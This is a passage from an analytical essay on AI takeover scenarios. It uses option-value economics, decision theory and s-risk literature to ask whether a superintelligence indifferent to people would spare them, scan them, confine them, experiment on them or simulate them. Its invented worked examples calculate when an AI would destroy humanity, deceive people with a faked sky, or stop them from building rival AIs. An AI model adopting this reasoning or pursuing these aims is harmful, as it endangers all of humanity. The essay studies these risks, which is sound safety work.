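Finally, the drug company knows what it is looking for and how much it would earn from finding it. The survey *The value of conserving genetic resources for R&D* criticises the search model for reducing an uncertain future to known and tractable problems. It argues that Weitzman's approach has the opposite fault, because it treats what society wants and knows today as having little bearing on future risks. A superintelligence would be somewhere in between. It would know a great deal about which facts were useful to it, but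 it might one day face a problem it had not imagined, and if it had already destroyed humans, the only source of the answer might be gone for good.

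## Uncertainty, irreversible loss and the value of waiting

A superintelligence that isn't sure what humans are worth to it could spare them for now and decide later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied the same choice for wild land, which people can clear but not restore. They found that someone who expects to learn more should be slower to do something irreversible than average costs and benefits alone would justify. The size of this adjustment is called quasi-option value. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, it arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the act is irreversible and delay brings new information.

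### A two-period example

Suppose an AI gains 1 unit in each of two periods by using humanity's resources. After the first period, it will learn whether humans can answer an important question. There is a 10 per cent chance that they can, and the answer would then be worth 15 units. These numbers are invented. In the last row, the AI makes a scan before destroying anyone, which saves 90 per cent of the informational value.

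| Policy | First period | Second period, if humans have the answer (10%) | Second period, if they don't (90%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Keep throughout | 0 | 15 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 15 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Scan, then destroy now | 1 | 14.5 | 1 | 3.35 |

If we ignore the scan for now, an AI that thought it had to choose once and for all would destroy humanity, because that is worth 2 and keeping humans is worth 1.5. Waiting is worth 2.4, because the AI can then keep humans if they turn out to be useful and use their resources if they don't.

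The quasi-option value is how much learning adds if the AI spares humans in the first period. Without learning, the best it could do would be to keep them in the second period too, for 1.5. With learning it gets 2.4, so the quasi-option value is 0.9. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain that Arrow and Fisher thought of this as a tax on the irreversible act. If an AI that ignores learning subtracts 0.9 from the value of destroying humans, it compares the resulting 1.1 with the 1.5 from keeping them, and correctly spares them.

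Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later defined a different option value for investors who can put off an investment they can't undo. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows how the two values differ. Dixit and Pindyck's value is the AI's gain from being able to wait, compared with the best it could do in a now-or-never choice. Here that is 2.4 − 2 = 0.4, which is also the value of the information by the standard formula. An AI deciding how much to give up for the chance to wait should use 0.4. The OECD, confusingly, calls Dixit and Pindyck's value the quasi-option value.

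The difference matters because a positive quasi-option value doesn't mean the AI should wait. Suppose the answer were worth only 10. Waiting would be worth 1.9 and destroying humanity now would still be worth 2, so the AI should destroy humanity. The quasi-option value would still be 0.9, but Dixit and Pindyck's option value would be zero. Fisher and Hanemann correct another economist for confusing quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, and point out that Arrow and Fisher never denied that an irreversible act could be right.

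Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where acting early may waste money that can't be recovered, but delay may allow permanent damage. If an AI delays its expansion, it permanently loses the galaxies that move out of reach in the meantime. It therefore can't follow a simple rule of avoiding irreversible losses.

### When a scan is better than waiting

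With the scan, destroying humanity is worth 3.35, or 0.95 more than waiting, because the AI uses humanity's resources in both periods and still has a 10 per cent chance of an answer worth 13.5. Destroying humanity would still be better with a much poorer scan, as long as the scan saved more than about 27 per cent of the informational value.

The information a scan misses matters more when the stakes are higher. If the scan saves 90 per cent of the information and the answer is worth *W*, scanning and destroying yields 2 + 0.09*W*, while waiting yields 0.9 + 0.1*W*. Waiting is better when *W* is more than 110. The AI could therefore still have a reason to spare people if a record loses a tenth of the information, but only if the lost part is worth more than what the AI gives up by waiting.

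The case for delay also depends on how the AI scans brains. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with *dependent learning*, in which only development reveals the facts. An oil company, for example, may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. If an AI could read a brain only by cutting it into thin slices, killing would become a way of getting information, and the usual case for delay would no longer apply. But an oil company needs only a few exploratory wells, and an AI might similarly learn most of what it wanted from a few brains. How many brains the information would justify destroying depends on how quickly the amount learned from each further brain falls.

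In practice, the value of waiting may matter less than simpler questions about what is worth keeping. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. In the example above, too, the possibility of a scan changes the best payoff more than the possibility of waiting does.

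### Option value as a plea for mercy

Miller and his co-authors put the option-value argument first in their 2023 letter. They reason that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, so it may later discover a reason to want humans. They also offer to have people build machines that would look for ways humans could be useful, if the AI allows a few centuries. Chakrabarti (2025) revised the letter and extended the plea to the rest of life on Earth. He added that humans may handle information in a way that complements the AI's, and that a few people in billions produce ideas unlike anything before them.

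A commenter on the 2023 letter answered in the role of an AI that cares only about making squiggles. This AI would probably keep humans at first, since doing so would take few resources. But its top priority would be to work out its best strategy, and it would eventually be able to think of everything. Its uncertainty would not protect people for long unless they were useful for making squiggles.

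How long that would take depends on how the AI searches. Suppose it uses the rule from the earlier examples, by which *n* failures in a row leave a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success on the next try. Suppose also that finding a use for humans would be worth 1,000 times what the AI loses by waiting for one more try. It should give up after 998 failures. If each try means watching humanity for a century, people are safe for almost 100,000 years, but they are safe for only about a day if the AI can test a thousand possible uses a day by thinking or running simulations. The commenter's objection is therefore strong against uses that an AI could evaluate by reasoning, and weaker against those it could discover only by waiting.

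Another forum user wrote a counter-letter urging a future AI not to preserve humanity at its present size. The user points out that Miller and his co-authors give no calculation showing that recreating humans would take more resources than keeping them. They accept that an AI might keep a small breeding population as a hedge against some future discovery, but note that we can conserve three-toed sloths without supporting a billion of them. This is a good objection to using option value to argue for keeping the whole population, since a smaller one would preserve much of the same option value.

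### Killing people reversibly

Miller and his co-authors ask an AI that is determined to kill everyone to first make sure it could bring them back. Turchin advises freezing or scanning people's brains first, with the same aim, and also asks the AI to kill people as late as possible. An AI that needed the Earth's material quickly could "borrow" human atoms by uploading everyone, then rebuild the Earth once matter and energy were more plentiful.

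This is humane advice to an AI that would otherwise destroy everything, but it weakens the argument for not killing people at all. Let *R* be what it would take to restore humanity in the two-period example. The AI could use humanity's resources in the first period, and restore people in the second only if they turned out to have the answer. Its expected total would be

1 + 0.1 × (15 − *R*) + 0.9 × 1 = 3.4 − 0.1*R*

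Waiting yields 2.4, so killing and restoring is better whenever *R* is less than 10, even though 10 is two-thirds of the answer's value. Keeping people alive is certain to use resources, while restoring them uses resources only in the unlikely case that the AI needs them. The less likely the AI is to need people, the more resources restoring them can take before keeping them alive becomes the better choice.

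Miller and his co-authors warn that resurrected humans would trust the AI less. That would matter if the AI needed their cooperation, but it could restore people from scans made before they knew of any danger. Chakrabarti sets a harder condition, that the AI be able to return the whole Earth to its earlier state. Rebuilding every forest, reef and soil would take far more than rebuilding people, and the result might still be imperfect. The OECD notes that irreversibility comes in degrees. A forest that grows back after farming may look like the original, but its ecology will be different.

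Once the AI has good scans and expects to be able to use them, quasi-option value gives it little reason to wait, even if no one is ever restored.

More broadly, Turchin advises the AI to postpone every irreversible act until it has either finished improving itself or built a complete model of the universe. Taken literally, this would forbid almost everything, including mining an asteroid, which destroys its original structure, and burning fuel, which uses it up. The AI would have to choose which irreversible losses to avoid, and to do that it would again need some idea of what each loss might be worth.

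### Uses the AI has not thought of

These calculations assume that the AI can list the ways humans might be useful and give each a probability. But some uses may be of a kind it hasn't conceived of. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, give an example from farming. Botanists found a wild relative of maize in a remote part of Mexico that was due for development. Farmers have to sow maize every year, but this grass comes up each year by itself, so a successful hybrid could save American farmers about $150 a hectare on 28 million hectares, or some $4 billion a year. Anyone who had listed the benefits of preserving that land before the discovery would have left this one out.

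The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have developed a theory of decisions under *unawareness*, where an agent hasn't thought of some possible outcomes. When the agent discovers a new one, it lowers the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion, so their relative odds stay the same. Suppose an AI is 99 per cent sure that humans are useless and gives 1 per cent to the only use it can think of. If it then thinks of a second use and gives that 10 per cent, the other two probabilities fall to 89.1 and 0.9 per cent, which is still a ratio of 99 to 1.

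This rule applies only after the discovery. Karni and Vierø's later work covers an agent that knows it may be missing something. Roughly, if *d* is the probability of an outcome it hasn't conceived of, the agent scores an act as

(1 − *d*) × (expected utility of the known outcomes) + *d* × (utility of the unknown)

The last number can be high for an agent that is hopeful about the unknown and low for one that fears it. The theory allows both, so it can describe an AI that keeps humans for their unknown uses or one that destroys them for their unknown dangers.

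An AI could try to estimate these numbers from experience, by checking how often it had discarded something and later wished it hadn't. This seems sensible, but most of that experience would come from a time when the AI knew less, and it would be judging humans by its experience with other kinds of things.

Anything could have an unknown use, so an AI that kept humans for this reason alone would have the same reason to leave Mercury and the asteroids as they are. The reason is stronger for humans than for a rock, because humans are more complex and would be harder to recreate. But this supports keeping hard-to-recreate things in whatever form uses the fewest resources. For example, plant breeders who wanted the Mexican grass needed its seeds, not the whole valley.

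Unknown uses affect what kind of record the AI should keep. In the 1960s the British biologist Derek Ratcliffe used old egg collections to show that peregrine falcons' eggshells had become thinner since the 1940s, which helped to reveal the harm done by the pesticide DDT. The collectors had gathered the eggs as a hobby, and their notes alone would probably not have been enough to show the thinning. Like those notes, a scan preserves only what its designer thought to measure, whereas a frozen brain may preserve other things too. An AI that took its ignorance seriously would therefore have some reason to follow Turchin's advice to freeze people as well as scan them. Unknown uses would give it a reason to keep people alive only if those uses depended on what the people did next.

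### A loss the AI cannot measure

Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, argues that an AI can't verify everything it would destroy, so it can't be confident that the loss would be small. Planets where many minds adapt to one another seem to be extremely rare, and Morris considers them exceptionally valuable as sources of information. Each mind's choices change the situation the others face, so what will happen can't be fully predicted from any snapshot, however detailed. An AI also can't inspect human experience from the inside.

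The claim about prediction resembles the argument from irreducibility, and a simulation of similar minds could be unpredictable in the same way. The claim about experience is different, because if experience affects what people do, the AI can study those effects without having the experience itself. If experience has no effect on anything the AI could ever observe or use, losing it would not reduce the number of paperclips. There may be an intermediate case, such as a way of solving problems that depends on consciousness and that no one has yet recognised, which would be another unknown use.

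The AI's inability to check also doesn't favour humans by itself. Morris points out elsewhere in the paper that AI systems cannot verify that people are conscious, and that this could justify harming them. If the AI could never find out what human experience is worth, it would learn nothing about this by waiting, and the OECD's condition for quasi-option value would fail. It would have to decide now how much weight to give that unknown value.

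Suppose the AI gives the unknown some weight, and the possible loss has no upper limit. For example, it might assign probability 1/2 to a loss of 3 units, 1/4 to a loss of 9, 1/8 to a loss of 27, and so on. The contributions to the expected loss are then 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on, which add up to infinity. Suppose also that keeping humans might cause harms with the same sizes and probabilities. The total is zero if the AI pairs each avoided loss with the harm of the same size, but infinite if it pairs each avoided loss with the next smaller harm. Expected utility theory gives no answer in this case, because the result depends on the order in which the AI adds the terms.

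An AI can avoid this if there is a limit to how much it can gain or lose. If it wants paperclips and can reach only part of the universe, the most it can lose is every paperclip it could have made there. It would accept a month's delay to keep humans only if it thought the chance that they were worth that much was greater than about 1.5 in 100 billion, so a tiny chance would be enough. A cautious AI might well think it can't be sure enough of anything to put the chance below that, but it would then have to be equally cautious about what could go wrong if it kept them.

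### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Turchin says that most of his arguments resemble Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even a small chance that God exists makes it worth believing, because the reward would be infinite. A standard reply is that there might instead be a god who punishes believers. An AI might likewise imagine that humans are essential to something enormously important, or that they will one day ruin everything in a way it can't foresee. If the two ideas are equally speculative, they seem to cancel out.

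Turchin replies first that he has many arguments, so their combined probability is not negligible even if each is weak. Forty independent arguments with a one in a million chance each would have a combined chance of about 1 in 25,000. But they aren't all independent, since a good enough record would defeat several at once. He also looked only for reasons to spare people. He reports finding new ones every day and thinks there are probably infinitely many, but someone looking for reasons to kill people could presumably keep finding those too.

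His second reply is that sparing humans is not acting, whereas Pascal's wager requires an action. This distinction doesn't matter to an agent that maximises expected utility. Sparing humans would also take continuous work if the AI were building a Dyson swarm, because it would have to keep Earth habitable.

His best reply is that the two sides are not symmetrical, because killing humans is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares them can still kill them later. This is right, although his claim that the AI would lose half of its possible options proves little, because those options could be worthless. Suppose humans have a probability ε of providing a benefit *B* and the same probability of doing harm of the same size. If the AI had to keep them forever, the expected benefit and harm would cancel. If it will discover the danger in time, it can keep humans in the good case and destroy them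 in the bad one, so it expects to gain ε*B*.

That is the gain when the AI always gets a warning and has no record to fall back on. Let *s* be the chance that a harm strikes before the AI can prevent it, for example because people have secretly built a rival. Let *f* be the fraction of the benefit that it could get from a record after killing everyone. Waiting is then worth ε*B*(1 − *s*), and making a record and killing everyone is worth ε*B* × *f*. If waiting also loses the AI an amount *c*, it should wait only when

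ε*B* × (1 − *s* − *f*) > *c*

Turchin's asymmetry is therefore real, but a good record or a danger that arrives fast enough can reverse it. Suppose the AI sees a one in a million chance that humans could improve everything it achieves by a thousandth, and a record would capture 90 per cent of that improvement. If waiting would delay the AI by a month, it should wait only if fewer than about 8.5 per cent of the possible harms would come without warning. If the record captured 99 per cent, the AI should not wait even if every harm came with a warning.

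Turchin adds that not all of his arguments depend on tiny probabilities, and puts the chance that an AI is in a simulation above one half. But the simulation argument doesn't involve information from humans. For the informational arguments, an AI might treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The speculative benefits and harms would then both disappear from the calculation, and even the small loss from a month's delay would be enough to decide against keeping people.

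It might have a good reason to adopt such a threshold. Turchin warns that people could use messages like his to manipulate an AI, by claiming that they can give it infinite utility or take that utility away. An AI that gave in to every such claim would end up working for whoever made the largest one. He accepts that his message would fail with an AI designed to ignore such arguments, and estimates a chance of about 1 per cent that his message or a better one would make an unsafe AI safer.

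## How many humans the calculation would keep, and in what condition

Even an AI that accepted one of Turchin's arguments would still have to decide how many people to keep and how to treat them.

### When full retention loses

The numbers and units in this table are invented. Each form of keeping includes the forms above it, so a living sample comes with a record.

| Form of keeping | Yield | Cost | Net | Extra yield over the row above | Extra cost |
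|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 90 | 0.01 | 89.99 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Sample of 10,000 people | 98 | 0.1 | 97.9 | 8 | 0.09 |
| Full retention | 100 | 5 | 95 | 2 | 4.9 |

Keeping everyone would yield 100 units of information and use 5 units of resources, a net gain of 95 units over keeping nothing. Keeping only the sample would net 97.9 units, because the people outside it add 2 units of information but use 4.9 units of resources. The AI would therefore keep only the sample, about one person in 800,000.

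Full retention would be the best option if its own cost fell below 2.1, or if every cost in the table fell to about 40 per cent of the figure shown. Costs would probably fall as the AI grew, so a very rich AI might keep everyone for a small amount of extra information, but it would still need some. Suppose a patient AI could house 10,000 people without slowing down, but would have to delay its expansion by a month to keep everyone. Information from the other eight billion would then have to improve its expected results by more than 1.5 parts in 100 billion, beyond what the record and the sample allowed.

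Full retention might be the better choice if the AI had questions that only a large society could answer. Ten thousand people can't fight a world war, run a global market or supply all the specialists needed to make a computer chip. In the example, full retention beats keeping the sample if such questions add more than 2.9 units to its yield and nothing to the sample's. But an intermediate population might answer most of them. If ten million people in habitats yielded 99.5 units and keeping them used 0.6, the net would be 98.9, more than in any row of the table. The AI would also have to leave such a society free enough for the answers to be informative, which would make it harder to stop people from building a rival.

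An alternative that uses fewer resources could also replace the sample. Suppose the AI ran simulations from the record, which raised the yield without any living people to 97.95 and used 0.03 units of resources in total. It would then net 97.92. Keeping the sample as well would add 0.05 units of information but use another 0.09 units of resources, so the AI would keep nobody alive.

People still keep horses, but far fewer than before cars replaced them. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, puts the fall at more than 80 per cent from the peak around 1910. An 80 per cent fall in today's human population would remove 6.4 billion people. Some horses stayed useful for farm work and sport, and others survived because their owners loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares think better technology would have left even fewer, since people might have preferred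 an artificial horse that was cheaper to own and more fun to ride. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares similarly argues that people keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the parts of a cow into anything more useful. An AI that kept humans only for their information would likewise keep fewer of them as it found better sources.

### The case for leaving people alone

An agent that cared only about information would treat people in whatever way gave it the most information for the resources it used. The argument from complexity implies that the agent would leave people alone, because interfering would spoil the data.

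The radio astronomer John Ball proposed an early version of this idea, with aliens as the observers, in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973). He wanted to explain why we see no sign of intelligent aliens even though they may be almost everywhere. Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, quotes Ball's suggestion that the aliens "have set aside the area in which we live as a zoo". Ball predicted that we would never find them, because they don't want us to and have the technology to prevent it.

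Later writers explained what the aliens might gain from this. Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, quotes a 1977 paper by T. B. H. Kuiper and M. Morris, who argued that complete contact with a superior civilisation would end our own development. Ball adds that we would have almost nothing left to discover, because the aliens could teach us. Centauri Dreams' *The Prime Directive* (2015) reports Robert Rood's remark that the only thing we could offer the aliens is new ideas, and that they would stop us from having any if they intervened.

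This is a good reason for an AI not to teach people what it knows. If it taught them its own physics, their physicists would no longer provide an independent check on that physics. In the earlier formula for correlated observations, contact with the AI raises the correlation between what people think and what the AI already believes, so it learns less from them.

But a superintelligence built on Earth would find it harder to keep such a zoo than Ball's aliens would. The aliens could watch a species that had never heard of them, whereas people would already know about the AI and would probably have worked with earlier versions of it for years. The AI might also have learned much of what it knows from human writing, so its ideas would not be independent of people's. It could raise a new generation of children who knew nothing about it, but that would be interference on a huge scale.

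*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) suggests that an alien AI might deliberately leave us alone because we could one day build an AI with algorithms very different from its own. A superintelligence on Earth, however, would have a strong reason to stop us from building another AI. The proposal does solve one problem with Ball's idea, that a single disobedient alien species could ruin the zoo for all the others. A network of merged AIs would avoid this problem because it would have no disobedient members, and a superintelligence without rivals would avoid it too.

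The zoo hypothesis is also not evidence that advanced minds treat informative species well. Ball argues that if someone out there could squash us and hasn't, then either we are "more valuable to him alive than squashed" or we aren't much in the way. But the lack of contact fits equally well with nobody being out there, which is the first possibility Ball lists. And humans may be in the way of an AI that wants the solar system's material.

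The example of isolated tribes doesn't help much either, partly because an indifferent AI would feel no guilt about how other societies have been treated. According to Centauri Dreams, guilt over what colonial powers did to other societies has driven much of the wider debate about non-interference, and anthropologists disagree about whether well-planned contact would be safe for the tribes.

Even perfect non-interference would not be kind. An AI that wanted to see how people manage on their own would have to let them die of diseases it could cure. It might step in to prevent extinction, since it would lose its source of information, but it would have no reason to prevent a famine.

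The AI might also have to deceive people. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) describes how aliens could hide among the asteroids, or surround the Earth with a virtual planetarium that made the universe look empty. An AI building a Dyson swarm would have much more to hide than a few probes. If it faked the sky, our astronomy would be wrong, and the AI could no longer learn anything from how free people study the stars.

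### The case for experiments

Ball's possibilities include aliens who ignore us, aliens who study us discreetly, and aliens who treat us as a laboratory experiment, which he calls the "Petri-dish Hypothesis". *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) points out that the observers' ultimate goal is knowledge whether they hide from us or experiment on the whole planet. An AI that wants to learn from people could therefore run either a zoo or a laboratory, depending on what it wants to learn.

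Watching is often not enough to establish causes. Imagine the AI wants to know whether poverty makes people break promises. It watches thousands of towns and finds that people break 27 per cent of their promises in poor towns and 13 per cent in rich ones. Poverty may still have nothing to do with it. Suppose half the towns have corrupt courts, and people there break 32 per cent of their promises whether the town is rich or poor, while people elsewhere break 8 per cent. If four-fifths of the towns with corrupt courts are poor, and only one-fifth of the others are, the AI will see the same percentages. Watching more towns won't help. But if it chose half the towns at random and made them poor, people would break about 20 per cent of their promises in both halves, and it would know that poverty was not the cause.

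A superintelligence would need such experiments less often than human scientists do. It could keep a record of every court and compare only towns whose courts were alike. But it would first have to realize that courts might matter, and it could not learn by watching how people behave in conditions that never occur.

An agent that wants information as a means also needs to know the effects of its own actions. Before offering a treaty to an alien species, it would want to know how evolved minds react to offers from something far more powerful. It could learn more about this by making offers to people than by hiding from them. Hiding would be more useful if it expected to meet civilisations that had developed alone and wanted to predict what they would be like when it arrived. Baum and colleagues give an example that requires hiding, in which aliens might stay out of sight to see whether we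 can become a sustainable society by ourselves before we can travel between the stars.

The AI could combine the two methods by leaving some habitats alone as a comparison group for its experiments in others. Some people might then live quite normally, but only as many as the comparison required.

### Egg-laying hens and relics

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence that kept humans would confine and breed them. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare humans to egg-laying hens. Hens survive because people have found no more efficient way to make eggs, but factory farms keep them in terrible conditions because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Farmers have also bred hens to lay faster, and have bred some meat chickens with breasts so large that they can't walk. Even farmers who know their cattle individually don't let them choose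 their own mates.

Some farms treat chickens better partly because people who care about chickens pressure them. Nobody would have the power to pressure a superintelligence on behalf of humans, so this reason for better treatment would apply only if the AI itself cared about them. Animal farming also may not last. Several companies are trying to make beef without cows, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect far fewer cows if people get better at rearranging atoms.

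Miserable hens still lay usable eggs, so this comparison works best for information that captivity doesn't spoil. If the AI wanted answers to puzzles, or recordings of how nerves respond to a drug, captive people might supply them as well as free people would. Suppose each captive supplied four-fifths as much information as a free person and took a tenth of the resources to keep. With the same resources, the AI could keep ten times as many people and learn eight times as much, if each additional person was as informative as the last. But it couldn't learn how free people behave by studying captives, however many it kept.

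The AI would also have less reason to economise than a farmer has. Feed and housing are a large part of the cost of an egg, whereas the 10,000 people in the table use 0.1 units and yield 98. If confinement cut the resources they use by nine-tenths, the AI would save 0.09 units, and it would lose more than that if confinement spoiled a thousandth of the information. An AI that kept only a small sample would therefore have little reason to crowd people together to save space. It would be more likely to confine them to control what happened to them, or because it feared what they might build.

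Breeding has a drawback too, because it changes what the AI is studying. People bred to be obedient or inventive would be poor evidence about how species evolve and behave when no one breeds them. This wouldn't matter if the AI just wanted surprising ideas, whatever their source, and breeding might then help a great deal.

Humans might also survive as relics. Besides the preserved brains and stored files described earlier, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* an AI occasionally running emulations of people in a controlled setting. They mostly expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, but say they can't rule these outcomes out. A preserved brain would presumably feel nothing. People disagree about whether an emulation would feel anything, but if it did, its life would consist of whatever test the AI was running it for.

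### Which information rewards a normal life

The disagreement between these two views is partly about which questions the AI would ask.

| What the AI wants | How it would get the most | What this would mean for people |
|---|---|---|
| How a civilisation develops by itself | Watch a whole society without being noticed | Freedom, along with wars and diseases the AI could have prevented |
| Ideas independent of its own | Withhold what it knows, and perhaps breed for originality | Some freedom of thought, but perhaps not of much else |
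| What makes people cooperate or fight | Run experiments, with a comparison group | Normal life for the comparison group only |
| How people respond to hunger, captivity or pain | Cause them | Suffering |
| Memories and genomes | Scan people once | No reason to keep them alive afterwards |

The case for non-interference is good for the first row and part of the second. For most other purposes, the case for experiments seems stronger, because an agent choosing between actions needs to know what each would cause.

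The AI would have even less reason to make people happy than to leave them free. Unhappiness might distort some of the information people supply, as stress does in studies of laboratory animals, and in those cases the AI would keep them comfortable. But if it wanted to know what ordinary human life was like, it would have to let people be as unhappy as they ordinarily are.

### Trading extinction for suffering

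A commenter on the letter that Miller and his co-authors published on 18 March 2023 worried that such appeals replace the risk of extinction with a risk of terrible suffering. The commenter doubted that the arguments would encourage an AI to maintain lives worth living, but wasn't sure they would change either risk very much. Miller and his co-authors did ask for decent treatment, writing that most people would happily keep producing training data if their environment were at least as good as it is now. But if people in worse surroundings produced equally useful data, an AI could keep them for that data without meeting this condition.

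Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that some futures would be worse than extinction, just as some lives are worse than death. They cite research in which a majority of seriously ill hospital patients judged that being unable to get out of bed, or depending on a feeding tube to live, would be worse than dying. The patients were mostly judging conditions they had not experienced. Still, an AI that kept human bodies alive with as few resources as possible might keep them in similar conditions.

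In a deliberately simple calculation, Sotala and Gloor count a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and no life as 0. On this scale, an appeal that turned certain extinction into survival would do more harm than good if more than half of the survivors' lives were mostly unhappy. Some lives may be much worse than an ordinary happy life is good. If each bad life counted as −9, the threshold would fall from half to one in ten.

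People with different moral views disagree about how much suffering would make survival worse than extinction. Classical utilitarians might accept a period of great suffering if it led to an even larger number of happy lives later. Others hold that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Sotala and Gloor suggest that people look for measures that reduce the risk of either extinction or suffering without increasing the other, instead of fighting over this disagreement. Getting an AI to care about people's welfare might be such a measure if it worked. Persuading an indifferent AI that people are informative is not, because it gives the AI a reason to keep them without a reason to treat them well.

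A *suffering risk*, or s-risk, is usually defined by its scale. Sotala and Gloor use the term only for severe suffering that would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. The suffering of ten thousand people in a laboratory would not come close to that, however badly the AI treated them. Simulated people could suffer on that scale because the AI could copy them in enormous numbers. On the earlier figures, the Sun's whole output could power simulations of a million human histories in about 22 minutes. At 100 billion lives per history, that would be 10^17 lives, about a million times as many as there have been on Earth. How the AI treated simulated people would matter morally only if they were conscious, but it would have no reason of its own to find out whether they were.

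A superintelligence could run these simulations without being cruel. It might want a reliable average over many histories, and most of those histories would contain wars, famines and plagues because human history does. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls such cases "incidental", meaning that the suffering is an unintended result of pursuing some large-scale goal, and distinguishes them from cases in which a powerful agent intends harm. An indifferent AI that deliberately simulated famines to study them would fall somewhere in between, since it would cause the suffering on purpose but only for the data.

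The AI could run the simulations from a record after the last human had died, or run them while people were alive and use the living to check the results, so the risk would remain whether or not humans survived. The more the AI thought it could learn about people, the more simulations it would have reason to run. An AI that thought humans had nothing to teach it might kill everyone, but it would not have this reason to simulate them.
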